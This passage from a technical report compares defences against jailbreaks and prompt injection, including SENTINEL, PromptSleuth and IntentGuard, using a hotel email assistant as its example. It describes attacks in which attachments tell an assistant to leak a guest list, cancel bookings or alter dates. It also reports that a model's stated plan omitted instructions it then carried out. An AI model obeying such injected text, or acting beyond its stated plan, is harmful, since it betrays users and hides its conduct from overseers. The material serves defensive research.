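R₁ is the stated intention and R₂ is the final answer. The plus sign joins two pieces of text. The second instruction, I₂, tells the model to answer the request while strictly following its own safety rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of jailbreaks, or four for the models where one attack wasn't available. They also measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model, a test called AlpacaEval. Each pair of figures shows the result without and with Intention Analysis:

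| Model | Average attack success rate | Seconds per sample | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% → 2.85% | 10.2 → 17.3 | 66.2% → 63.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% → 1.11% | 15.1 → 22.1 | 71.4% → 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-67B (four sets) | 60.0% → 3.73% | 168 → 198 | 86.4% → 78.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 13.8% → 0.06% | 7.4 → 10.6 | 78.8% → 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (four sets) | 3.96% → 0.16% | 6.1 → 8.3 | 80.3% → 76.6% |

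The method worked very well on the Vicuna models, which had little safety training. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and the newer ones had less to gain. Adding a simple reminder to behave responsibly lowered the attack success rate on Llama3-8B to 0.13%, almost as low as Intention Analysis did. Zhang and colleagues say their method doesn't significantly reduce helpfulness, but Llama3-8B's win rate fell by 9.2 percentage points, which seems a large loss for so small an advantage over a reminder.

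The way they counted successful attacks may also overstate the method's effect. For most of the jailbreak sets, an attack counted as failed if the answer contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". A model that has just discussed whether a request is legal may use such a word and still comply. This can't explain the whole effect, because on the one set where another model judged the answers, the attack success rate for Vicuna-7B still fell from 48.4% to 3.42%.

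### Whether the stated intention matters

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. The attack success rate rose as they replaced more intentions, but it stayed below 10% even when they had replaced all of them. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, in which an analysis comes before the answer. However, the prompt kept its instructions about safety and legality throughout the test, and these may account for much of the resistance by reminding the model to be careful.

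They report that most models recognised the intention behind more than 90% of the jailbreaks in one set. But they counted a reply as a success if it began with the required opening words, because they had found that a correct analysis then followed. Models do worse on more difficult prompts. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to label and asked people to write down what each user wanted. Different people's descriptions of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical in meaning. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of only 0.50 to the human ones.

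Ferrao and colleagues trained safety classifiers to state the user's intent before labelling a prompt harmful or safe. Accurate statements of intent did help when used in training. The classifier with the best average result on five outside tests earned a reward only when its label was correct, and a larger reward if its stated intent also matched the human description.

A model can also state the intention correctly and still comply. MPT-30B, an open model from 2023, stated an intention for nearly every jailbreak in one set but gave a harmful answer to 19.3% of them. Intention Analysis has no code that checks R₁ and stops the process. If the first call reports that the user wants help with a fraud, the second call still runs, and the only protection is that the model may refuse.

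The second formula also contains U, so the answering call receives the whole original request, including the text that disguises it. Intention Analysis therefore provides no isolation, unlike the hotel's cascade. To abort a request before it is answered, a developer would have to add a check between the two calls.

Since nothing separates the two calls, a single call could do the same work. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking the model to think about the intention and then answer, all in one prompt:

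| Attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks | No defence | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4% | 5.50% | 0.31% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.4% | 1.13% | 1.12% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 45.8% | 39.0% | 6.12% |
| Average seconds per sample | 13.2 | 12.6 | 19.5 |

The second call added nothing for Vicuna-13B, but it turned a nearly useless defence into a useful one for ChatGLM-6B, the smallest model in the test. A separate call also allows a different model to be used for each job. When Vicuna-7B stated the intention and Vicuna-13B answered, the attack success rate on another set was 1.25%, close to the 0.64% that Vicuna-13B achieved alone.

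### Stopping an answer partway through

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called SENTINEL that does enforce an abort. SENTINEL infers what the user wants by comparing the request with the beginning of the answer, rather than by asking the model. This relies on the theory that the answer to a disguised request will resemble the hidden request more than the disguise. For example, if someone hides a question about explosives in a request for a poem, the poem will still be about explosives.

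SENTINEL divides the request and the partial answer into short overlapping stretches of 5, 10 or 15 tokens. It represents each stretch by a list of numbers taken from inside the model, so that stretches with similar meanings have similar lists. It then gives each stretch a weight, choosing the weights that minimise:

pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

Here p holds the weights for the request and q those for the answer, and each set adds up to 1. The table D₁₂ contains the distances in meaning between the request and the answer, D₁₁ those within the request, and D₂₂ those within the answer. The first term favours stretches of the request that closely match stretches of the answer. Without the second term, all the weight could go to a single matching pair, which might be too short to show what the user wants. Chen and colleagues set α, which balances the two terms, to 0.25.

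The program keeps the tokens with the highest weights and discards the rest, at several levels of strictness. It chooses two of the resulting fragments that differ from each other and measures how harmful they look. For this it uses the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal numbers that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A fragment's score s is the extent to which the model's internal numbers point in that direction. SENTINEL halts the answer and adds a refusal if the average score is above a threshold τ:

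average s > τ, where τ = μ + 2σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the scores of harmless prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them lie above the threshold. SENTINEL repeats the check every 10 tokens, up to 10 times, so it covers only the first 100 tokens of an answer.

Chen and colleagues tested it with seven kinds of jailbreak on four models. They also measured refusals of ordinary harmless prompts and of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, from a collection called OR-Bench. The attack figures below are averages over the seven kinds, and each pair shows the result without and with SENTINEL:

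| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary prompts refused | OR-Bench questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 22.4% → 2.4% | 0.9% → 3.1% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 18.4% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.5% → 2.9% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

The matching step appears to matter, unlike the wording of the intention in Zhang and colleagues' test. When Chen and colleagues gave tokens random weights instead, the system often mistook jailbreaks for harmless prompts.

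They also compared SENTINEL with Intention Analysis. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate over six kinds of jailbreak was 2.6% with SENTINEL, 5.9% with the two-call version of Intention Analysis and 12.4% with the one-call version. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the rates were 3.5%, 8.8% and 16.6%. Intention Analysis did slightly better on two of the six kinds but considerably worse on long, elaborate ones. In one case, the model wrote some of the forbidden text while describing the intention in the first call, then refused in the second. A program that uses the two-call version should therefore never show the user the output of the first call.

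Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, designed specifically against SENTINEL and with full access to the model. It succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. Hiding the intent from SENTINEL tended to make the model's answers drift away from the harmful request, while keeping them on topic exposed the intent again. This is encouraging, but SENTINEL's own developers ran the test, and on only one model, Vicuna-7B. The attack also tried to mislead the matching step rather than directly target the harmfulness score, which another attacker might target.

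The models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and all of them were old by 2026. Leading models have had far more safety training, so they may gain less from the method. A hotel that rents its model cannot use SENTINEL or Anthropic's probe.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

SENTINEL's worst side effect is that it makes the system refuse more borderline but harmless questions. On Llama3-8B, it raised the refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench questions from 7% to 30%. Chen and colleagues present this as a good balance because some competing defences refused far more, up to 88% on Llama2-7B. But one defence on that model refused only 23%, compared with SENTINEL's 34%, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often against it. Developers can reduce either refusals or successful attacks by changing the threshold, but that change alone will increase the other.

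A hotel guest might write that she has forgotten the code to the safe in her room and ask how to open it, and a thief could send the same message. A model asked for the message's "essential intention" can only guess which of them wrote it. The hotel can learn more from the sender's login and booking than from the wording, and it can send someone to open the safe after checking the sender's identity.

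People also disagree about intent. Ferrao and colleagues had more than one person label some of their difficult prompts as harmful or safe. The labelers' agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their labels matched the original dataset's on only 72% of prompts. A screen's error rate on such prompts therefore depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

For most hotel emails, refusals of ordinary requests matter more than refusals of borderline ones. SENTINEL raised the share of ordinary prompts that Llama3-8B refused by about 2.3 percentage points. If the same increase applied to hotel emails, the hotel would refuse about 230 more in every 10,000. Few guests ask a hotel for help with weapons or fraud, so almost all of these refusals would affect honest guests. The hotel would do better to use an intent screen sparingly and send doubtful messages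 to staff.

### Why stopping jailbreaks doesn't stop prompt injection

These experiments measured whether a model produced forbidden content at the user's request. None of them tested a model that reads a stranger's document while working for an honest user, or one that can change a booking. A low attack success rate in these tests therefore doesn't show that a system can resist prompt injection.

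Suppose a hotel guest asks to move her booking, and her attachment tells the assistant to send the hotel's guest list to an outside address. A screen that reads only her message will correctly approve the request, and the attachment will reach the model unless something else stops it. A screen that reads both may flag the demand for personal data, which is suspicious in itself. But if the attachment instead said to cancel her booking, the screen would have no grounds to flag it, because that instruction breaks no content rule.

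Intention Analysis has a further problem here because it prompts the model for the intention of a single request, and the email now contains two from different people. The model may answer that the guest wants to move her booking and send out the guest list, attributing the attacker's request to her. Even if it describes both requests correctly, the second call still includes the attachment, and the model must decide what to do.

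SENTINEL could identify the wrong intention for a different reason. If the attachment has hijacked the model, the beginning of the answer will match the attacker's instruction. SENTINEL would then treat that instruction as what the user wanted and check only whether it looked harmful, and a cancellation would probably get a low harm score. In the comparison with Intention Analysis, the jailbreak type closest to the hotel's problem is the one that mixes harmful and harmless requests. It was also the most successful against SENTINEL, at 6.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and 8.7% on Qwen-2.5-14B, although the harmful part still asked for forbidden content.

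Matching might be more useful if the program also recorded who wrote each part of the input. An answer that mostly matched the attachment would then be a warning, even if it looked harmless. To act on it, the program would have to compare the task with the one the guest had authorised.

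## Detecting a task the user did not ask for

A gate has to list the tasks it finds in the input and compare each one with the task the guest authorised. Otherwise it would miss a harmless-looking instruction that she never gave, such as a cancellation hidden in a flight notice.

### Comparing the tasks in one email

Suppose the guest asks to move her stay by a day, and the attachment contains three instructions she hasn't noticed. A gate might find these tasks:

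| Task | Where it appears | Part of the assistant's normal work? | Did the guest ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the booking by a day | her message | yes | yes |
| Cancel the booking | attachment | yes | no |
| Email the guest list to an outside address | attachment | no | no |
| Reconfirm the flight with the airline | attachment | no | no |

A gate that compares tasks only with the assistant's normal work will miss the cancellation. It may also miss the guest list if the developer has defined that work loosely. For example, *AttackEval* (2026) describes a test assistant that may answer only email-related queries, with a check that flags tasks unrelated to email. That check could miss an instruction to send the guest list to a stranger, because this is arguably an email task.

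Comparing tasks with the guest's request catches both attacks. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor model that works this way. It receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the assistant's response, and its written rules treat a request for work beyond the user's task as an injection. The hotel has to take the authorised task from the guest's message alone, so that the attacker's task can't become part of it.

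The last task in the table is an ordinary reminder that the airline wrote for its passenger. A gate that stopped every email containing an unrequested task would stop this email even if it contained no attack. The program can often move the booking and ignore the rest.

### How PromptSleuth compares tasks

Attackers can word an injection in endless ways, but they always want to add a task. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, build a detector on this idea. It works in three steps:

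1. A model summarises the developer's standing instructions and the user's input as short tasks of two to five words, such as "send email". The summary should strip away any disguise in the wording.
2. The model labels each task in the input as related or unrelated to the permitted task.
3. The program groups the related tasks together. If any task falls outside the group, it treats the whole input as an injection.

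If the permitted task is managing email, "reply to email" is related to it and "send API token" is not (an API token is a password for software). Wang and colleagues publish a simplified prompt that combines all three steps in a single call, so a developer can add PromptSleuth to a cascade as one gate.

The published prompt and the formal algorithm use different rules for the final decision. The prompt tells the model to report an injection if any task in the input is unrelated to any permitted task. Read literally, this would block a date change at a hotel whose assistant also answers questions about breakfast, because the two tasks are unrelated. The algorithm flags a task only if it is unrelated to every other task, including the others in the input, so two injected tasks that were related to each other would both pass. The hotel should instead flag any task that is unrelated to every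 task on its authorised list.

PromptSleuth takes the permitted task from the developer's instructions, which suits direct injection, where the user is the attacker. For the hotel's attachment, it would have to take the permitted task from the guest's request instead.

### A benchmark with three levels

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, PromptSleuth-Bench, with three groups of attacks. Some imitate the developer's instructions, some hide a task inside ordinary-looking input, and some apply pressure, such as threats or promises of reward. The Easy level uses attack methods from earlier benchmarks, with one task per prompt. The Medium level adds new methods, and the Hard level mixes legitimate and injected tasks in the same prompt.

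They tested eight earlier defences. Four of these, called Instructional, Sandwich, Random Sequence and Delimiter, add wording or markers to the prompt. *MetaPI* (2026) describes Sandwich as restating the user's task before and after each piece of outside text. Known-Answer gives a model a test task with a known answer and checks whether the input diverts it. DataSentinel trains a model for this kind of detection, while SecAlign trains the answering model to prefer the authorised instruction. PromptArmor asks a model to find injected text and then deletes it. According to *MetaPI*, PromptArmor's model judges outside text without seeing the user's task, so it cannot compare the text with the task.

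In the table, the first figure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a defence flags. The second is the false-negative rate, the share of attacks it misses.

| Defence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four defences that change the prompt | 0% / – | 100% / 88–99% | 83–90% / 31–38% |
| Known-Answer | – | 0% / 100% | – |
| SecAlign | – | 50% / 60% | 60% / 70% |
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 40% / 55% | 100% / 28% |
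| PromptArmor | 0.7% / 3.7% | – / 12% | 12% / 35% |

Wang and colleagues show the missing figures only in a chart. Some of the other figures are hard to believe. At the Medium level, the four defences that change the prompt flagged every harmless prompt and at most 12% of the attacks, so reversing their verdicts would have produced a good detector. These defences normally give no verdict, so it is unclear what a false positive means for them.

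For PromptSleuth itself, there are results by test set and model, but not by level. AgentDojo, the third test set, simulates assistants that use tools for jobs such as banking and travel:

| Defence | DataSentinel's own test set | PromptSleuth-Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 5.0% / 66.7% | 0.0% / 48.8% |
| SecAlign | 0% / 59.7% | 45.5% / 49.5% | 38.6% / 86.6% |
| PromptArmor | 0.7% / 3.7% | 9.3% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 11.7% |
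| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 14.5% / 0.1% | 2.9% / 5.3% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.4% / 3.4% |

PromptSleuth missed far fewer attacks than the other defences on the two harder sets. But DataSentinel's overall miss rate of 66.7% on PromptSleuth-Bench is higher than its rate at any of the three levels, which can't be right if the overall rate is an average of them. The results on AgentDojo are probably a better guide, since other researchers built it.

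All of these results come from fixed attack sets, which can be misleading. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe training a small guard model on known attacks until it made no mistakes on the original set. When they changed the content of the attacks but kept their structure, the guard missed 85 of 100. PromptSleuth has no training examples to memorise, which should help it with new wording, but nobody in these tests rewrote an attack to get past it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports that no type of detector did best on every test set, and that a simple method based on word counts stayed competitive on harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

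### What the error rates would mean for the hotel

The share of flagged messages that are attacks depends on how many harmless messages a detector flags, as well as on how many attacks it misses. PromptSleuth's low miss rate therefore doesn't show that an input it flags is almost always an attack, though Wang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose again that the hotel receives 10,000 messages, 20 of which contain an injection. At the AgentDojo rates for GPT-5-mini, PromptSleuth would catch about 19 of the 20 and flag about 240 harmless messages, so only about one flagged message in 13 would be an attack.

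With GPT-4.1-mini, the false positives on PromptSleuth-Bench came mainly from summarising texts that contained passages that looked like tasks. A travel document full of reminders to the passenger could cause the same mistake. Smaller models did worse. On a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of the attacks, often because it turned the data into a list of tasks and overlooked the injected one.

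Asking the model for an explanation didn't reliably help, although it did in the jailbreak screens that use reasoning before a vote. It raised GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate from zero to 14.9% and nearly doubled the time per check. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three steps already serve as reasoning, so a written explanation only distracts the model.

A check took 1.8 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini would exceed the ten-second limit in the gate sketched earlier for the hotel, but a longer limit would be fine for email.

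Short summaries also hide important differences. On AgentDojo, PromptSleuth had trouble distinguishing pairs such as "book the cheapest hotel" and "book the most expensive hotel", and it sometimes treated "write an email" and "send an email" as the same task. A summary such as "change booking dates" would fit both the guest's request and an attacker's request for a different month, whereas code can compare the separate fields of the hotel's record exactly.

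### IntentGuard and what the model plans to do

Text can contain instructions that a model has no intention of following. If a student asks for a summary of an email, for example, the model may read a professor's directions for submitting homework without trying to submit anything. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, therefore ask which instructions the model itself intends to follow. Their defence, IntentGuard, works in three steps:

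1. The model lists the instructions it plans to follow. The program inserts text at the start of the model's written reasoning to make it begin the list, and again at the end to make it revise the list before acting. The prompt also includes an example in which a model first leaves out an injected instruction and then adds it.
2. The program looks for the source of each listed instruction. It compares the instruction with overlapping stretches of the input and counts a match when their word-overlap score reaches 0.7 out of 1.
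3. If an instruction matches untrusted text, the program either asks the user to confirm it or masks that text and runs the model again.

If the hotel's model listed "move the booking" and "email the guest list", the program would trace the second instruction to the attachment and block that instruction. This works even if the injection misleads the model, as long as the model lists the injected instruction. Intention Analysis also makes a model state an intention, but no code acts on the statement.

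Kang and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Each pair in the table shows the result without and with IntentGuard:

| Model and benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | 46.8% → 4.3% | 51.5% → 71.6% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
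| gpt-oss-20B, AgentDojo | 49.1% → 5.1% | 45.2% → 67.3% | 64.9% → 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Mind2Web | 46.2% → 5.2% | 61.2% → 75.6% | 84.0% → 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, Mind2Web | 48.3% → 6.1% | 53.4% → 69.2% | 74.0% → 74.5% |

The attacks in this table used fixed templates, and PromptArmor let through about a quarter of them. With IntentGuard, attack success rates rose to between 8.5% and 10.9% under the strongest adaptive attack, compared with 72% to 100% without a defence.

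IntentGuard had almost no effect on useful work and raised no false alerts on harmless tasks. But AgentDojo has only 97 such tasks, so an actual false-alert rate of about 3% could also produce none. A harder test would include documents that contain legitimate instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo has no such documents.

### Whether the model's list is honest

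IntentGuard can block only what the model puts on its list. To find out how often the list was accurate, Kang and colleagues compared it with what Qwen3-32B actually did on AgentDojo under the adaptive attack, which tried to keep the injected task off the list:

| | Not on the list | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Model did not carry out the instruction | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Model carried out the instruction | 10.9% | 19.3% |

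In most of the 5.3%, the model tried to carry out the instruction but used the tool wrongly. The 10.9% are the dangerous cases. They make up 36% of the instructions the model carried out (10.9 out of 30.2), and all of them were missing from its list. Kang and colleagues present the list as unfaithful for only about one instruction in nine, but that figure includes the many instructions the model never carried out, which are easy to leave off the list correctly. The table appears to combine the user's instructions with injected ones, so the 36% isn't the share of successful attacks that IntentGuard missed, but it does suggest that stated reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model will do.

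Kang and colleagues have the same model list its instructions and act on them in a single call, because they expect a model to describe its own plans best in the context where it makes them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides evidence for a separate call. It tested models on web pages with injections, once as detectors and once as assistants doing a task. When a model followed an injection as an assistant, it also flagged that page as a detector 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. A separate screening step could have prevented many of these failures, but it would also have blocked harmless pages, because even the strong detectors in this test rejected many of them.

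The hotel may be unable to use IntentGuard, which needs to insert text into the model's reasoning. Providers of rented models generally don't allow this. The hotel could still ask for the list in a prompt, but Kang and colleagues found that models don't follow such a request consistently.

### A coordinator before the model or a guard after it

A separate screening step can run before the main model or after it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built both versions in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). In one, a coordinator classifies the user's input, passes safe input to the main model and answers anything else with a fixed refusal. In the other, the main model answers first, and a guard checks the answer for policy violations, signs of an attack and the wrong format before the user sees it.

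The coordinator keeps an attack that it recognises away from the main model, so the system doesn't have to generate a full answer. But it has to predict what the input would do, and it can't inspect material that the main model fetches later. The guard checks what the model actually wrote, but if the model can use tools, this check comes too late. The hotel's assistant might already have sent out the guest list by the time the guard approves its reply. A useful guard would have to check each tool call before the software performs it.

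Hossain and colleagues collected 55 attacks and ran them 400 times in all on applications built with ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, two models that were already old in 2025. Half of the runs had no defence:

| Defence | Different attacks | Successes without the defence | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 15 | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Guard | 15 | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Filter with fixed patterns | 25 | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

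The perfect scores don't show which design is better, because the two were tested on different attacks. They are also weak evidence that either design would stop new attacks. If the 15 attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, a defence that stopped all 15 could still fail on about 18% of attacks. The pattern filter also stopped every attack, but its patterns came from the same collection of attacks it was tested on.

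Hossain and colleagues say that harmless requests continued to work normally, but they report no figures, so we can't rule out that the coordinator refuses nearly everything. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) did test harmless prompts, in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. Their main classifier checks which words a prompt contains and doesn't compare tasks. It missed 3.5% of attacks and blocked 13% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the hotel would wrongly stop about 1,300 of every 10,000 harmless emails.

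### Documents that properly contain instructions

Many legitimate documents contain instructions. A travel agent might write to ask a hotel to put a guest in a quiet room, and a grammar checker might send a writing assistant an instruction to shorten a sentence. A detector that treats every instruction as an attack will block both.

Jia and colleagues sort inputs into three classes, according to whether they contain instructions that conflict with the authorised task, instructions that support it, or no instructions. Their detector, AlignSentinel, uses a small classifier trained on the attention between the outside text and the user's request. Attention is the set of numbers inside a model that determine how much each word in its input affects its processing of the others.

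They also built a benchmark with all three classes in eight areas, such as shopping and messaging, and used it to test five earlier detectors. For injections in tool results, DataSentinel wrongly flagged 46% of harmless inputs in the language area and 48% in entertainment, but no more than 6% in any other area. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, flagged no harmless inputs but missed 70% to 100% of the attacks. The better version of AlignSentinel averaged error rates of at most 3% on each of three open models.

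AlignSentinel had an advantage because GPT-4o had written both its training examples and the test, although the two covered different agents. Only one small test used attacks that adapted to the detector. Like SENTINEL, AlignSentinel won't work with a rented model, but the hotel could still use its three classes by asking a judge whether an instruction supports the guest's request, conflicts with it or is meant for somebody else.

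The judge would still have to decide what counts as support. A quiet room fits reasonably well with a request to move a booking, although the guest didn't mention one. An upgrade to a suite might fit too, but it costs money. The hotel could accept requests from a document when they cost nothing and are easy to reverse, and ask the guest about the rest.

### A user who asks the assistant to follow a document

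Comparing tasks is harder when the guest writes, "Please make the changes in my travel agent's letter." She has authorised changes, but nobody can list them without reading the letter, which is untrusted text.

User requests in realistic tests often leave something open. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 user tasks and 560 injection cases, and it includes helpful instructions from third parties because earlier benchmarks had none. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts those 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user leaves the action open in 12 tasks and only the details open in 30. The other 18 are fully specified, and only in those could a gate compare both actions and details with the user's words.

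Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the document as trusted. But this means trusting every line of it, including any that someone else has added. The hotel can do better by listing the tasks in the letter, dropping any that the guest has no right to request, such as sending out the guest list, and emailing her the rest to confirm. She still has to read the email carefully, because an injected cancellation would stay on the list, since she has the right to cancel her own booking.

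### False information without an added task

An attacker can also keep the guest's task but change its details. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls an injection "on-topic" if it is meant to cause an unauthorised change to the information or actions in the user's task. If the injection changes only the details of the planned actions or the wording of the reply, it is "content-only manipulation". An instruction to record the guest's arrival as 14 June when she asked for 13 June would be both.

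Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks like this on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They started from a correct answer or action and had a language model write injections that would change a small part of it to make it wrong or harmful. In one case, the user asked for a recurring payment of 50, and the injection changed the amount to 51. For comparison, they also tested ordinary injections with unrelated instructions, such as setting a new password. They fixed the attacks before the test and made three attempts per task on each model.

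Every model did worse against attacks that stayed close to the user's task. On tasks such as answering questions from a document, attacks aimed at producing an incorrect answer succeeded at least once on a larger share of tasks than unrelated demands did, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For attacks aimed at producing a harmful answer, the difference was 1.7 to 17.3 points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, unrelated demands succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks, but attacks aimed at an incorrect answer succeeded on 36.7%.

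Part of the gap may come from how Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks. The model that generated the attacks close to the user's task was given the task and a correct answer, while the unrelated demands came from a general list. A real attacker who sends a hotel a fake flight notice knows roughly what the guest will ask for, but not her exact words. Still, a low success rate for attacks that make unrelated demands doesn't show that a model will keep a date or an amount correct.

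PromptSleuth would probably summarise the guest's request and the altered one as the same task and allow both. IntentGuard is more likely to catch the change, provided the model lists the instruction to alter the date and the program traces it to the attachment.

But the attachment can mislead the model without containing an instruction. It can give the wrong arrival time for the flight, and the model will use it as if it were true. A model may also mistake an attacker's data for another part of its prompt, as *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) explains. In the hotel's case, a line in the attachment might look like an entry from the booking database.

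Neither case contains an unauthorised task, so a gate has to check the information itself. The hotel's code should read the booking record from the database and ignore any copy in an email. If the new date appears only in the attachment, the program can ask the guest to confirm it before changing the booking.

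## Limiting what one step can pass to the next

If a gate uses a language model, one hostile message may mislead both the gate and the main model. The hotel can rely less on the gate if its program limits what the step that reads untrusted text can do and pass on.

### Whether more AI can solve the problem

Five days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) argued in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* against the most commonly suggested defences. These were using a model to screen each input or output for signs of an attack, and repeating the developer's instructions after the user's text. Willison pointed out that a hostile message can also tell the screening model to report that nothing is wrong, and Marco Bueno had already written such a message.

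Willison also argued that a filter that works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers look for the other 1%. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A developer can find the mistake that allowed an SQL injection and be certain of the fix, but can't know whether a patch that relies on another model is complete. A day earlier, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that every upgrade of the main model reopens the question, since the new version may interpret the same prompt differently.

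Using a second model to check the screening model, as Armstrong and Gorman suggested, still leaves the system open to attack. If the second model reads the original message, the attacker can target it too. If it reads only the screening model's yes or no, it can't detect whether the attacker forced that answer. If it reads the screening model's explanation, the attacker may have shaped that text.

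The *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores every test with ordinary code, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model judging the result.

A filter can still reduce harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that filters make attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, but that no filter of this kind can guarantee protection. Willison conceded that a defence that works 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications.

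Models have become harder to hijack since then. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to try to extract a secret from his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, by emailing it. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded. In his running collection of notes, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison says this matches his experience, but he still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

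The value of a partial defence depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. A filter that stops 95% of attempts to alter bookings would save a hotel a lot of trouble, because staff can usually correct the rest. The same filter is a poor way to protect the guest list, because an attacker needs to steal it only once.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports that published detectors and specially trained models often fail adaptive tests, which use attacks designed to beat them, even when they do well on fixed tests.

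### A reading step without tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that an attacker can hijack the model. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. This is why the step that reads attachments in the hotel's cascade has no tools.

Cline, the developer of a coding assistant, used an AI system to read problem reports from the public and let it run commands. According to Willison, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could exploit this to get the keys for publishing new versions of the software. The system that read the reports didn't have the keys, but it shared stored files with a process that did. Cline was slow to act on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version. Isolation therefore has to cover shared files and databases as well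 as the messages between steps.

The reading step must still pass something on, or it would be useless. The hotel can restrict it to typed output, meaning a fixed form such as a number, a date or one item from a list. Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has written. None of these has room for an instruction, but free text does:

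| What the reading step passes on | The most a hijacked step can do with it |
|---|---|
| Arrival date | give a wrong date |
| Intent, from a list of five | turn a date change into a cancellation |
| Whether the flight notice mentions a delay | give the wrong answer |
| Free-text summary of the notice | give a new instruction to the next model |

Suppose the record holds one of five intents, one of 365 arrival dates and a stay of 1 to 30 nights, which makes 5 × 365 × 30 = 54,750 possible records. An attacker with full control of the reading step can send any of these records to the next step, but nothing else. The hotel can work out in advance the worst harm each kind of record could cause, which it can't do for every possible paragraph of text.

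This protection depends on code that enforces the types. When a step should return a date, the program should convert the model's output into a date and write that date out again, because text that begins with a date could continue with an instruction. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. A short text field gives weaker protection than a true type. For a coding assistant that has to use other people's software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only a strictly formatted description in which, for example, function names have at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this, but they don't rule it out.

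Free text can even carry an injection from one document to the next. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that instructions hidden in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the document it was helping to write. Anyone who used the new document with Copilot could then spread them further. Willison notes that after 144 days to work on the problem, Microsoft still had no fix that covered this whole class of attack.

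Typed output can still be false. A valid but wrong date could leave the guest without a room, so the hotel has to check the date against her message or ask her to confirm it.

### The Dual LLM pattern

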